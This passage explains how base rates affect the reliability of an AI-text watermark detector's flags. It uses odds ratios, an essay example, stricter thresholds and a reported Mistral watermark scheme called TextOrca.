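| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |

The detector is the same in every row. Its flag multiplies the odds that a text is watermarked by the ratio of the two rates:

odds after the flag = odds before × TPR / FPR

Here the ratio is 80. If 10% of texts are watermarked, a flag raises the odds that a text is watermarked from 1:9 to about 9:1. If only 1% are watermarked, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to about 0.8:1, so a flagged text is still slightly more likely to be unmarked.

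The share of texts that are watermarked depends on which providers' models people use, as well as on how many people use AI. If a fifth of a school's essays are AI-written but only one in 20 of those comes from a model with OpenAI's watermark, then 1% of the essays carry it. An AI-text classifier with the same error rates as the watermark detector would correctly flag more essays, because it is meant to detect all the AI-written ones, which are a fifth of the total.

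When watermarked texts are rare, a stricter threshold makes a detector's flags much more reliable. Under the normal approximation, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the share of 200-token watermarked texts caught from 80% to about 53%. If 1% of 10,000 texts are watermarked, the detector would then give 53 correct flags and about ten false ones, so 84% of its flags would be correct instead of 45%. For 400-token texts, the share caught would fall from 95% to about 81%, and 89% of the flags would be correct. These estimates are rough because they assume all watermarked texts have the same entropy.

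Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a distortion-free watermark based on the same selection rule as Aaronson's, with several secret keys so that repeated answers vary. Its detector, TextOrca, groups tokens by probability and weights the groups differently. It calculates exact, conservative p-values, so it needs no sample texts to set a threshold. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at the stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of texts were watermarked, about 90% of the flags at those rates would be correct.
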